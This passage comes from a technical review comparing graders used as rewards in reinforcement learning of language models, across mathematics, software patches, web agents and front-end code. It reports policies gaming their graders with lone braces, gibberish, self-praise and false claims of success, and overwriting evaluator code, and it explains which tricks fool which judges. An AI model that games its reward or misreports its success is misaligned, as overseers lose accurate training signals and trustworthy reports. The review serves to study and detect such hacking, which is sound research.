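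Fine-tuning the small model to grade made it more accurate on fixed responses but much worse as a reward source. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But about 450 steps into training a policy with this grader, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell. The policy had learned to output a single opening brace or a long string of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The same grader failed on two other datasets. The policy trained with it scored 35.9% on the science test, slightly below its starting score.

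This was the only grader that the policies hacked, so Huang and colleagues also attacked the graders directly. They took 471 problems and replaced the answers with 13 kinds of fake, such as empty symbols or a sentence claiming the answer is correct. On the six kinds in the main results, general-verifier accepted up to 28.5% of the fake answers and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted up to 77.9%. The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without reasoning, never accepted more than 1.1%. When they trained a policy with xVerify-3B as the grader, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

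They attribute the difference to the written reasoning, which a fake answer can steer before the model reaches its verdict. That may be part of it, but Qwen2.5-72B also writes its reasoning and accepted at most 1.3% of the same fakes. xVerify was also the only family in the test that gives a verdict without reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the opposite when they trained policies on open-ended requests, where only the judges without reasoning led to obvious reward hacking. Both results could be right, because comparing a short answer with a reference is a much narrower job than scoring an essay.

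The low rate for Qwen2.5-72B is surprising, because it accepted two-thirds of near-empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The difference is probably due to the prompt. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for general models left out the question, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving it out almost eliminated these errors in mathematics. A model's rank among graders can apparently depend on whether its prompt includes the question.

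Rule-based rewards can have exploitable parts too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy trained on a rule-based mathematics reward focused too much on format, while a policy trained with a language-model judge learned to fool the judge, even though the judge had the true answer.

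### Software: tests that tie and models that believe the agent

Most of the software comparisons measure how well a grader chooses among patches. An agent writes several patches for each of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, the grader picks one, and the score is the share of bug reports for which the chosen patch passes the benchmark's own tests. The graders can't see those tests.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two graders on 26 attempts per task by the paper's own 32-billion-parameter coding agent. The first grader ran the project's existing tests, discarded patches that broke them, and counted how many newly written tests each remaining patch passed. The second, a 14-billion-parameter model, read the bug report, the patch and the whole trajectory, then gave a probability that the attempt was correct.

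They scored almost the same for different reasons. The tests often couldn't separate the candidate patches because, on most tasks, fewer than 20% of the new tests gave different results for the best-ranked right and wrong patches. Many new tests did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed on the correct fix. On a few tasks, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a right one.

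The model rarely produced ties, but it relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the patch, its selections solved 37.6% of tasks instead of 42.8%, so the trajectory evidently contained useful information. In one wrong attempt that the model accepted, it gave the most attention to the agent's statements that the fix worked, though attention is weak evidence of what caused a verdict. Relying on the agent's account would make the model risky as a training reward, because a policy can learn to announce success whether or not it has fixed anything.

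Combining the model's score with test results worked much better than using either alone. Jain and colleagues kept only the candidates that the model scored highest, then added the number of tests each one passed to its score. The model's score lies between 0 and 1, so in this second step it only breaks ties between candidates that passed the same number of tests.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, ran a similar comparison with 16 attempts per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository and wrote either a test file or a rubric. The rubric's criteria cover whether the patch edits only the right places, meets the request, avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and should run correctly. GPT-5 then graded each patch against the rubric without running the code. It also graded the patches without a rubric, as a simple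 classifier. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the agent's commentary from all the graders because of the weakness that Jain and colleagues had found.

The coding agents differ in strength, so the last column shows how much of the possible improvement each grader achieved, where 0% is the score without selection and 100% is the score with a perfect pick every time.

| Study and coding agent | Grader | Tasks solved | Share of possible gain |
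|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 32B agent | Tests | 43.7% | 31% |
| | Trained model | 42.8% | 28% |
| | Both | 51.0% | 55% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | Tests | 33.6% | 38% |
| | GPT-5, no rubric | 37.1% | 50% |
| | GPT-5, with rubric | 40.6% | 63% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Tests | 49.0% | 36% |
| | GPT-5, no rubric | 50.2% | 41% |
| | GPT-5, with rubric | 54.2% | 56% |

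On the same benchmark, tests did slightly better than a model in Jain and colleagues' study but worse than GPT-5 in the other. Much of this difference is probably because Jain and colleagues used a much smaller model than GPT-5 and their tests included the project's existing ones.

All these figures are somewhat circular, because the benchmark's own tests define which patches are correct. OpenAI's audit showed that those tests sometimes reject good fixes, and Rajan's audit found that they sometimes accept bad ones. A grader that rejected a patch because of a bug the tests had missed would be marked wrong.

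Raghavendra and colleagues compared rubric scores with test results for code patches. The two mostly agreed, and a patch that passed the tests scored higher than one that failed about 89% of the time. They then asked GPT-5 whether the rubric's complaints were useful for patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It judged 54% of them useful, most often because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% included criteria that demanded one particular fix or contradicted the request. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so people would need to check a sample before anyone relied on the 54% figure. Even the projects' own fixes lost points, mainly because the rubrics were too strict about where the edits should go. Tests that require the original programmer's class names are similarly too strict and fail good patches.

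### Adding a model's score to a test reward

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, went beyond selection and trained coding agents with different rewards. Their grader, SWE-RM, reads a whole trajectory and outputs a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the attempt is to be right. They combined it with the test result as

$$r = s + \begin{cases} 1, & \text{the patch passes} \\ -0.5, & \text{the agent did not finish} \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

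A passing patch gets a reward of at least 1 and a failing patch gets at most 1, so the model's score can't rank a failing patch above a passing one. The score ranks passing patches against each other and failing patches against each other, so the policy can still learn when every attempt in a group fails.

The agent trained with the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 51.8% for the one trained with tests alone. The agent trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first and then fell behind. The table gives these agents' scores on other benchmarks, along with those of an agent trained with a less accurate and poorly calibrated grader.

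| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated grader | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM and the tests did about equally well when used alone, while the two model graders gave very different results. The choice of model therefore mattered more than whether a model or tests did the grading.

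A grader can be good at selecting the best attempt and still fail as a training reward. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two graders that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. One supported steady training, and the other made it collapse. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses the score of every attempt. The grader that failed was worse at separating right attempts from wrong ones. Its AUC, the chance that a random right attempt scores higher than a random wrong one, was 0.095 lower. Its calibration was also about three times worse, meaning its scores were further from the actual success rates. Because it was worse in both respects, the experiment can't show which fault caused the collapse.

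SWE-RM's training labels came from running tests, so it is not independent of them. It may still avoid some of their faults, because it was trained on many tasks and an unusual test on one task has little influence. But a fault common to most test suites would affect it too.

Unlike tests, model graders must also fit the whole trajectory into their context window. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, typical of earlier graders, a version of SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of the trajectories in one evaluation. With 128,000 tokens it could score 99.5%, and the share of tasks solved by the trajectories it selected rose from 67.4% to 73.0%. Some of the weakness of older model graders may come from trajectories that were too long to fit.

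### Web browsing: strict rules and credulous judges

The labels are strongest for web agents. For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents on five benchmarks. Six web-agent specialists labelled the trajectories for success, side effects and pointless repetition. On a subset that two of them labelled independently, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

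Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the benchmarks' official rules and with 12 language-model judges. The rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected nearly half of the successful runs. In one example, the question was which national park is closest to Maine's largest city. An agent that gave the right park in a full sentence failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. The judges accepted 71.5% to 89.8% of successful runs, but their highest precision was 69.8%, from a judge based on GPT-4o.

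Precision makes the rules look like the better reward source. The Youden index $J$, which subtracts both error rates from one, favours the judge. For WebArena, the paper's percentages are enough to work out the counts:

| WebArena runs | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs accepted, out of 119 | 64 | 106 |
| Failed runs accepted, out of 191 | 17 | 45 |
| Precision | 79.0% | 70.2% |
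| $J$ | 0.45 | 0.66 |

The rules rejected 229 runs, but 55 of them (24%) were successful. Dong and colleagues found a similar share, 5 of 23, in a smaller audit of the same benchmark.

The theory of Rad and colleagues would predict faster learning with the judge if all these errors were random, but the judge's mistakes don't look random. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal only put it in the basket, and the judge described it as bought. A policy could learn to exploit the first kind of mistake on almost any task by ending with a confident report.

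An experiment by Lù and colleagues with a GPT-4o mini judge suggests how much these judges depend on the agent's account. When the judge saw the agent's reasoning and actions along with the final page, as a screenshot, a text outline or both, its precision was between 61.5% and 64.5% and its recall between 78% and 86%. Without the final page, precision fell only to 60.7%, while recall fell to 74%. Seeing the page helped the judge recognise successes but did little to stop it from accepting failures.

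The judge was far worse at detecting side effects. At best, 7.2% of the runs it flagged had any, so penalising flagged runs in training would mostly punish harmless behaviour. These judges ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do better at both tasks.

The rules also changed the ranking of the agents. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o under the rules (29.5% against 25.6%), but GPT-4o scored higher when experts graded the work (42.3% against 33.3%). The rules' high precision did not hold on AssistantBench, where agents answer questions by searching the open web. It was 25.0% there, while most of the judges reached 70% or more, although that benchmark has only 33 tasks.

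### Front-end code: reading a page or using it

A web page can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. *The Verification Horizon* describes two ways to grade such pages. A static judge checks the source code and screenshots against a list of about 26 items. In the interactive method, one model plans a complete list of clicks, scrolls and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and a judge grades the recording along with the source code.

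The static judge ranked eight models by the quality of their pages much as people did (the rank correlation was 0.81 or 0.90, depending on the judge model). But when comparing two pages, it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, which is low even if ties were counted as disagreements. Averaging over 671 tasks hides most mistakes on single pages, but a policy in training gets a separate reward for each page.

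When the Qwen team used static judges as the reward, policies wrote longer and longer styling and script code to raise their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team says this is because extra code earns no reward unless it changes how the page behaves. The interactive judge still reads the source, so length could in principle bias it too.

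This is the weakest of the comparisons. The paper shows the growth in length only as a curve and gives no error rates for the two kinds of judge on the same pages. In a separate test, the interactive judge chose the best of four pages as training examples, which raised a model's score from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark graded by people. This supports using the interactive judge, but the test had no matching run with a static one.

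### Complementary errors without a ranking

| Domain | What counts as right | Program | Model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4o's labels, partly checked by people | Precision 0.99 or higher, recall 0.86–0.93 | Trained graders: precision 0.98–0.99, recall 0.91–0.97, but one was hacked in training | Policy reached 57.3%, against 55.0% with rules |
| Software selection (Jain and colleagues) | Benchmark's tests | 43.7% of tasks solved | 42.8% | 51.0% |
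| Software selection (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Benchmark's tests | 33.6% and 49.0% | With rubric: 40.6% and 54.2% | Not tested |
| Software training (Shum and colleagues) | Benchmark's tests | Policy reached 51.8% | Slower late progress than combined | 54.8% |
| Web browsing (Lù and colleagues) | Experts' labels | Precision 83.8%, recall 55.9% | Most precise judge: precision 69.8%, recall 83.1% | Not tested |
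| Front-end code (*The Verification Horizon*) | Team's test scores | Not tested | Static judges: code kept growing | Judge with browser: stable length, higher scores |

In the three studies that combined a program with a model, the combination beat the program alone. This fits the kinds of mistakes each makes. A model can catch a rule's mistakes about notation, such as rejecting "45°" because the key has π/4, and running the code can catch the mistake when a model accepts an agent's false claim of success.

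The right way to combine graders still depends on their error rates. Rechecking the rule's rejections works in mathematics because most of the wrong answers are easy for a model to recognise. On WebArena, the same method would accept every run that either the rules or the GPT-4o judge accepted. Lù and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed, but the counts above limit how precise the method could be. At best, it would accept all 119 successful runs and 45 failed ones, giving a precision of 73%, compared with 79% for the rules alone. Accepting only runs that passed both graders would raise precision but reject at least 55 of the 119 successes.

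The table doesn't support a general ranking of the sources, because its rows use different tasks and definitions of a right answer, and most of the model graders are at least a year old. Even within software, two studies that shared a benchmark and its tests ranked tests and model graders in opposite orders when they used different grading models and wrote their own tests in different ways.

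## Does accuracy measured before training predict how a source holds up during it?

Developers usually choose a grader by its accuracy on a fixed set of labelled responses. This rules out very bad graders, but it is a poor guide to which of the better ones a policy will exploit, because training moves the policy away from the ordinary responses in the test set and towards whatever the grader over-rewards.

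Suppose a judge accepts 2% of ordinary wrong answers and 90% of responses that consist of a single opening brace. If the untrained policy writes the brace in one of every 1,000 wrong responses, the judge's false-positive rate is 2.1%. A test set with 500 wrong responses would contain no brace at all about 60% of the time. If training then raises the brace to 80% of wrong responses, the same judge has a false-positive rate of 72%. More generally, let $f_k$ be the rate at which the judge accepts wrong responses of kind $k$, and $q_k(t)$ the share of wrong responses of that kind at training step $t$. Then

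$$\rho^+(t) = \sum_k q_k(t)\, f_k.$$

A test before training estimates this sum for one set of shares, and training tends to raise the shares for which $f_k$ is high.

### What a benchmark score can tell a developer

In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,000 questions and its reference answer with one right and one wrong response, labelled by people. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems using several graders. Two judges that scored 92.0% and 94.8% on the benchmark produced clear gains. The researchers write that weaker judges, which in this experiment were Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61.0%), "may even degrade" the policy.

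Because half of the benchmark's responses are correct, $J$ is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.62 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.22 for Llama-3.2-3B. Random errors at those levels should slow a policy's learning without lowering its accuracy. If training with such a judge does lower the policy's accuracy, the judge's errors are probably systematic, or its $J$ is much lower on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark.

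How graders rank also depends on which responses are in the test. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two.

| Grader | Accuracy, ordinary set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |

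Math-Verify scores far below the three general models on the ordinary set but above all three on the hard set. This reversal is partly due to how the hard set was made, which was by using disagreements among five judges, including Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Also, 70.9% of the responses in the hard set are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would be 70.9% accurate, nearly matching GPT-4o.

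xVerify-0.5B is a small model trained only to compare answers. *xVerify* (2025) reports that it beat every other method tested except GPT-4o. On the ordinary set here, it scores almost ten points below Qwen3-4B, one of the two judges that trained a policy well. A developer who went by that score would reject it, although it turns out to be one of the hardest graders to fool. Yan and colleagues themselves list reward hacking as a problem that their benchmark does not address.

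### A policy can outgrow its grader without cheating

A grader's error rates can also change because the policy's honest mistakes become more convincing. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judge the answers without seeing a reference. Stronger models' wrong answers were much harder to catch, while their right answers were only slightly easier to recognise. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier in this study rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models and 17% of those from strong ones.

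If that verifier accepted 90% of right answers throughout, its $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. A developer who tracked only precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, could miss this drop. If the weak model is right 30% of the time and the strong one 80%, precision rises from 55% to 81% because the strong model makes fewer mistakes, even though the verifier accepts that model's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones.

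The verifier rejected right answers more often on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that it rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. These errors are therefore most likely on the problems where a policy's successes are rarest and most useful for training.

Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models, so their results do not show how fast a grader deteriorates as a single policy improves. Gupta and Joshi mention one training run in which a process reward model became less accurate over time, but they know of no direct measurement of how much fixed tests understate exploitable errors. A reference answer should reduce this deterioration because it gives the judge something to compare with. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference from the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

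Switching to a stronger verifier may not help much. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when the answers came from strong models, because neither filtered out many errors.

### Biases planted on purpose

Real judges have many overlapping biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has found, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. In their setup, called CHERRL, one judge scores the response against a rubric, and a second judge checks for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

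$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The rubric score alone serves as the reference for quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two tasks, general instructions and medical questions. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

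The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature is associated with successful responses early in training. It is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10% of successful responses and 20% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.44. The last column compares the trained policy with one trained on the rubric score alone, using IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for medicine.

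| Feature and task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Points lost on benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of blessing, medicine | 1.02 | step 68 | 4.2 |
| Chosen words, medicine | 0.91 | step 91 | 3.0 |
| Chosen words, instructions | 1.09 | step 116 | 6.0 |
| Fixed format, instructions | 0.86 | step 301 | 6.0 |
| Self-praise, medicine | 0.57 | step 460 | 11.3 |
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | step 478 | 9.6 |
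| Words of blessing, instructions | not given | never | not given |
| Fixed format, medicine | not given | never | not given |

The bonus was the same size in every run, so its size cannot explain why one bias took seven times as long to exploit as another. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a feature common in good responses spreads along with them, even before the policy responds to the bonus, while a feature found mostly in bad responses is held back by the penalty those responses receive. The pattern is fairly clear for six runs, though the feature with the highest ratio was only the third to be exploited.

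Self-praise was the last exploit to begin on both tasks and also the most harmful. It did 1.6 times as much harm as either of the other features on the instruction task, and 2.7 to 3.8 times as much on the medical task. A short trial run would therefore tend to find only the milder biases. One possible reason for the greater harm is that a feature with a low odds ratio goes with poor answers, so rewarding it promotes those answers too. This would fit Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, where triggers that accompanied worse-than-average responses did the most damage.

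How easily the model can produce the feature also matters. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the chosen words every time and praised itself 95% of the time, but it got the fixed format right only 66% of the time. After exploitation began, the format took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In most other runs, the planted feature became much more common within 100 steps.

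Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the two runs without exploitation to those features being rare on those tasks. The odds ratio compares two groups of responses but doesn't measure how common a feature is overall.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will find first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, put frequency into their prediction. A policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes tries and that the judge sometimes rewards. They therefore multiply the two rates. If $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p_k$ the starting policy's rate of producing trick $k$, and $f_k$ the judge's rate of accepting it, the trick's exposure is

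$$E_k = N\,p_k\,f_k,$$

the number of undeserved rewards expected at each step. With 256 responses per step, a trick that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 5.1. One that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy produces only 0.3% of the time has an exposure of 0.7.

Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 known tricks, including empty symbols, stock openers and false claims that the answer is correct. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, used them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some with the tricks. Each trick made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these rates across three versions of the policy, so the trick a judge rewarded most often was common in one version and rare in another. They recorded every exposure before training the policies with seven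 different judges.

A policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs.

| Measure taken before training | First exploits identified, out of 12 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate for the trick | 6 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate of producing the trick | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | not applicable | 0.379 |

AUROC here is the chance that an exploited trick has a higher risk score than an unexploited one. Random scores would give 0.5, so the 0.379 for accuracy means that exploits were more common with the more accurate judges. The comparison covers only four judges and does not establish that accuracy causes exploitation, but it does show that accuracy did not protect against it.

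Huang and colleagues compared two judges in mathematics, a small reasoning model and a grader fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned grader was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone brace as correct on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. Policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one. xVerify-0.5B accepted each of the trick answers on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

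Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. The starting step was close to inversely proportional to exposure, and by then each exploited trick had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two tricks, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited and either the acceptance rate or the production rate predicted the other. Exposure predicted the exploited trick correctly in all six runs. In four more runs, the researchers blocked one trick by rule, and exposure correctly predicted the next trick to be exploited in three of them.

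All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where GRPO gives more weight to each reward. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two-thirds of responses to easy ones. An undeserved reward therefore produced an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. A judge that works in a trial on easy problems may still fail on the difficult set a developer wants to use.

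Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that takes this into account. If $\bar r$ is the judge's overall acceptance rate for the starting policy, the score is

$$\frac{p_k\,(f_k-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}.$$

The score is negative for any trick that the judge accepts less often than the policy's average response, since using such a trick lowers the expected reward. It reached an AUROC of 0.993. It also helps explain the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked trick, where the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time but accepted 26% of all responses, so the policy had little to gain from using it.

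The method's main weakness is that the researchers put the tricks into the policy themselves. Unseeded policies exploited nothing within 300 steps, and two of CHERRL's biases took longer than that. The method can rank known tricks, but it can't anticipate new ones, such as the invented content policies that fooled reasoning judges. It also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a second trick that the judge accepted more readily, even though that trick's exposure before training had been lower.

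### Testing whether a grader ranks responses correctly

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task with an exact grader for both answers and explanations. In the task, access rules allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination website. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out every smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. The true score rewards citing the right features and penalises citing irrelevant ones.

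The researchers then made seven kinds of degraded grader. Before training, they gave each one pairs of explanations with known scores and measured its selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse explanation, counting ties as half. The table covers most of the graders and shows two results where they ran training twice. The 4-billion-parameter policy's true score before this training was 0.731.

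| Grader used as the reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
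| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Except in the last row, the true score generally falls as the selection error rises. The grader that checked whether the cited features were sufficient was easy to exploit, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient list insufficient. In one run, it gave the trained policy an average score of 0.940 on new cases, while the true score was 0.667. In one explanation, the policy cited eight features when three would have been sufficient.

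The grader in the last row had the highest selection error but did less damage than the one above it. Every response soon stated the right decision and got full marks, so the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A fixed test can't show how quickly this will happen, so Arunkumar and colleagues add a short training trial, in which they count how often all responses in a group get the same reward.

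The judge's result partly explains why accuracy misleads. At the start of training, the judge gave explanations an average score of 0.884 when they deserved 0.731, and the researchers expected the policy to exploit this. Instead, the policy improved about as much as it did with the exact grader. Uniform overrating cancels out in GRPO, as long as the grader ranks the responses correctly. The researchers used this judge in only one run.

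They also argue that overrating is worse than underrating. For the same selection error and the same share of useful training steps, graders that scored explanations too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. But a harsh grader isn't necessarily safe. Misreading 15% of features lowered a grader's scores on average, yet it harmed the policy about as much as the worst of the generous graders did.

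The formula for the size of the damage, fitted after the first set of runs, did not hold up well either. In ten runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency grader again lowered the true score every time, but by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally. Attempts to find the cause failed. The test seems useful for identifying risky graders, but it can't yet predict how much harm they will do.

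### Habits from earlier training

If a trick's starting frequency matters, so does the data used before reinforcement learning. Developers often first train a model to imitate solutions from a stronger one, and some of those solutions may cheat. Lyu and colleagues cite Countdown-Code, a 2026 study by Khalifa and colleagues in which the model could overwrite the code that tested its work. When about 1% of the imitation data contained such cheating, the behaviour returned during reinforcement learning.

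Gupta and Joshi's summary of the same study is less clear-cut. Cheating took hold at similar rates, in two of six cases with the contaminated data and two of eight with reinforcement learning alone, but the policies' true performance collapsed in the former and only levelled off in the latter. At its height, cheating made up 80% to 90% of responses. Removing cheating from imitation data is still sensible because it takes little effort and lowers the starting rate, but it does not make a weak grader safe.

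Early monitoring can also give false reassurance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and Tang in which the policy could overwrite its evaluator. The policy tried and failed, largely stopped, then tried again later and succeeded. In the worst case, a small model, Phi-4-mini, cheated in 99.9% of its responses and solved only 1.2% of tasks. A measurement between the failed and successful attempts would have shown cheating in decline. Exposure would also have been low then, because failed attempts earn no reward.

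### Measuring errors on the policy's own responses

These results favour measuring a grader's error rates on responses from the policy it will train, at the start and end of training. The first measurement should separate different kinds of wrong response, because an overall false-positive rate hides a rare trick that always works. It also needs a large sample to catch such a trick. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited no trick with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step, though in three of the runs with two planted tricks, a trick that started between 0.89 and 1.46 took over later. A trick that the judge always accepts has an exposure of 1.92 when it makes up 0.75% of responses, which is about 30 of the 4,000 responses they sampled for each policy but only one or two in a sample of 200.

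The second measurement can detect problems that the first can't, including new tricks, more convincing mistakes and exploits that replace earlier ones. Both measurements need labels from a source other than the grader being tested. People should check some of those labels, because the policies that got undeserved high scores from reasoning judges also got them from the stronger model used for evaluation.

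Measurements taken during training can show when exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs from their six exploited runs, without the rubric-only scores or the identity of the planted bias. The agent compared early responses with late ones and placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Monitors that read each step's responses separately missed exploitation in three of the six runs, because a response that praises itself may look normal unless it is compared with what the same policy wrote 400 steps earlier.

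## How is disagreement between sources measured, and what does it show?

Comparing two automated graders is an easy way to look for errors because they can score all of a policy's outputs, while people can label only a small share. The rate of disagreement shows how often at least one grader must be wrong, but it misses cases where both make the same mistake.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a test suite and a judge grade the same 100 patches. The tests pass 60, the judge passes 70, and 50 patches pass both.

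| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Tests fail | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 70 patches. Some of that agreement would occur even if their verdicts were unrelated. By chance alone, both would pass 42% of the patches (0.6 × 0.7) and both would fail 12% (0.4 × 0.3), which makes 54%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders get from chance towards perfect agreement:

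$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

Correcting agreement for chance matters in training because pass rates rise as the policy improves. Two graders that each pass 95% of responses would agree on 90.5% of them even if their verdicts were independent.

The judge and the tests disagree on 30 patches in the table. For 20 of them, only the judge gives a pass, so either the judge has made a false positive or the tests have made a false negative. For the other 10, only the tests give a pass, so the false positive would be the tests' and the false negative the judge's. If the judge supplies the reward, the 20 are the ones to inspect first. Ray calls such cases exploit candidates when the second grader is stricter.

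### What a dispute proves

When two graders disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates as shares of all responses, $d$ the share on which they disagree, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. Then

$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2b \ge d.$$

In the example, the two error rates must sum to at least 30%, so at least one grader is wrong on 15% or more of the patches. The disagreement rate doesn't put a useful upper limit on the error rates, because both graders can make the same mistake. For example, if both wrongly accept empty responses, they agree on every empty response.

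In Xin's earlier audit of answer checkers, where every rejection was an error, two settings of Math-Verify rejected about 20% and 58% of the answers and disagreed on 49.9%. By the formula, about 14% of the answers must have been wrongly rejected by both settings. Comparing the two settings could not have revealed these shared errors.

Reviewers can measure the difference between two graders' error rates by labeling only the cases where the graders disagree. Suppose the tests and the judge disagree on 30 of 100 patches, and reviewers side with the tests on 18 of them. The tests were wrong on 12 and the judge on 18, so the judge's error rate is 6 points higher. Mistakes that both graders make don't affect this difference, because they add equally to both rates. To find the error rates themselves, reviewers also have to label a sample of the patches on which the graders agreed.

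### Error rates without labels

With three graders, it is sometimes possible to calculate how accurate each one is without labelling anything. Suppose each grader $i$ is right with a fixed probability $a_i$, on good and bad responses alike, and the graders' errors are independent. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j).$$

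Write $J_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is the Youden index when the two error rates are equal. The equation then simplifies to

$$2p_{ij} - 1 = J_i J_j.$$

Graders with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 agree at rates of 0.74 (first and second), 0.66 (first and third) and 0.62 (second and third). Someone who knows only these three rates can double each and subtract one, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

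$$J_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

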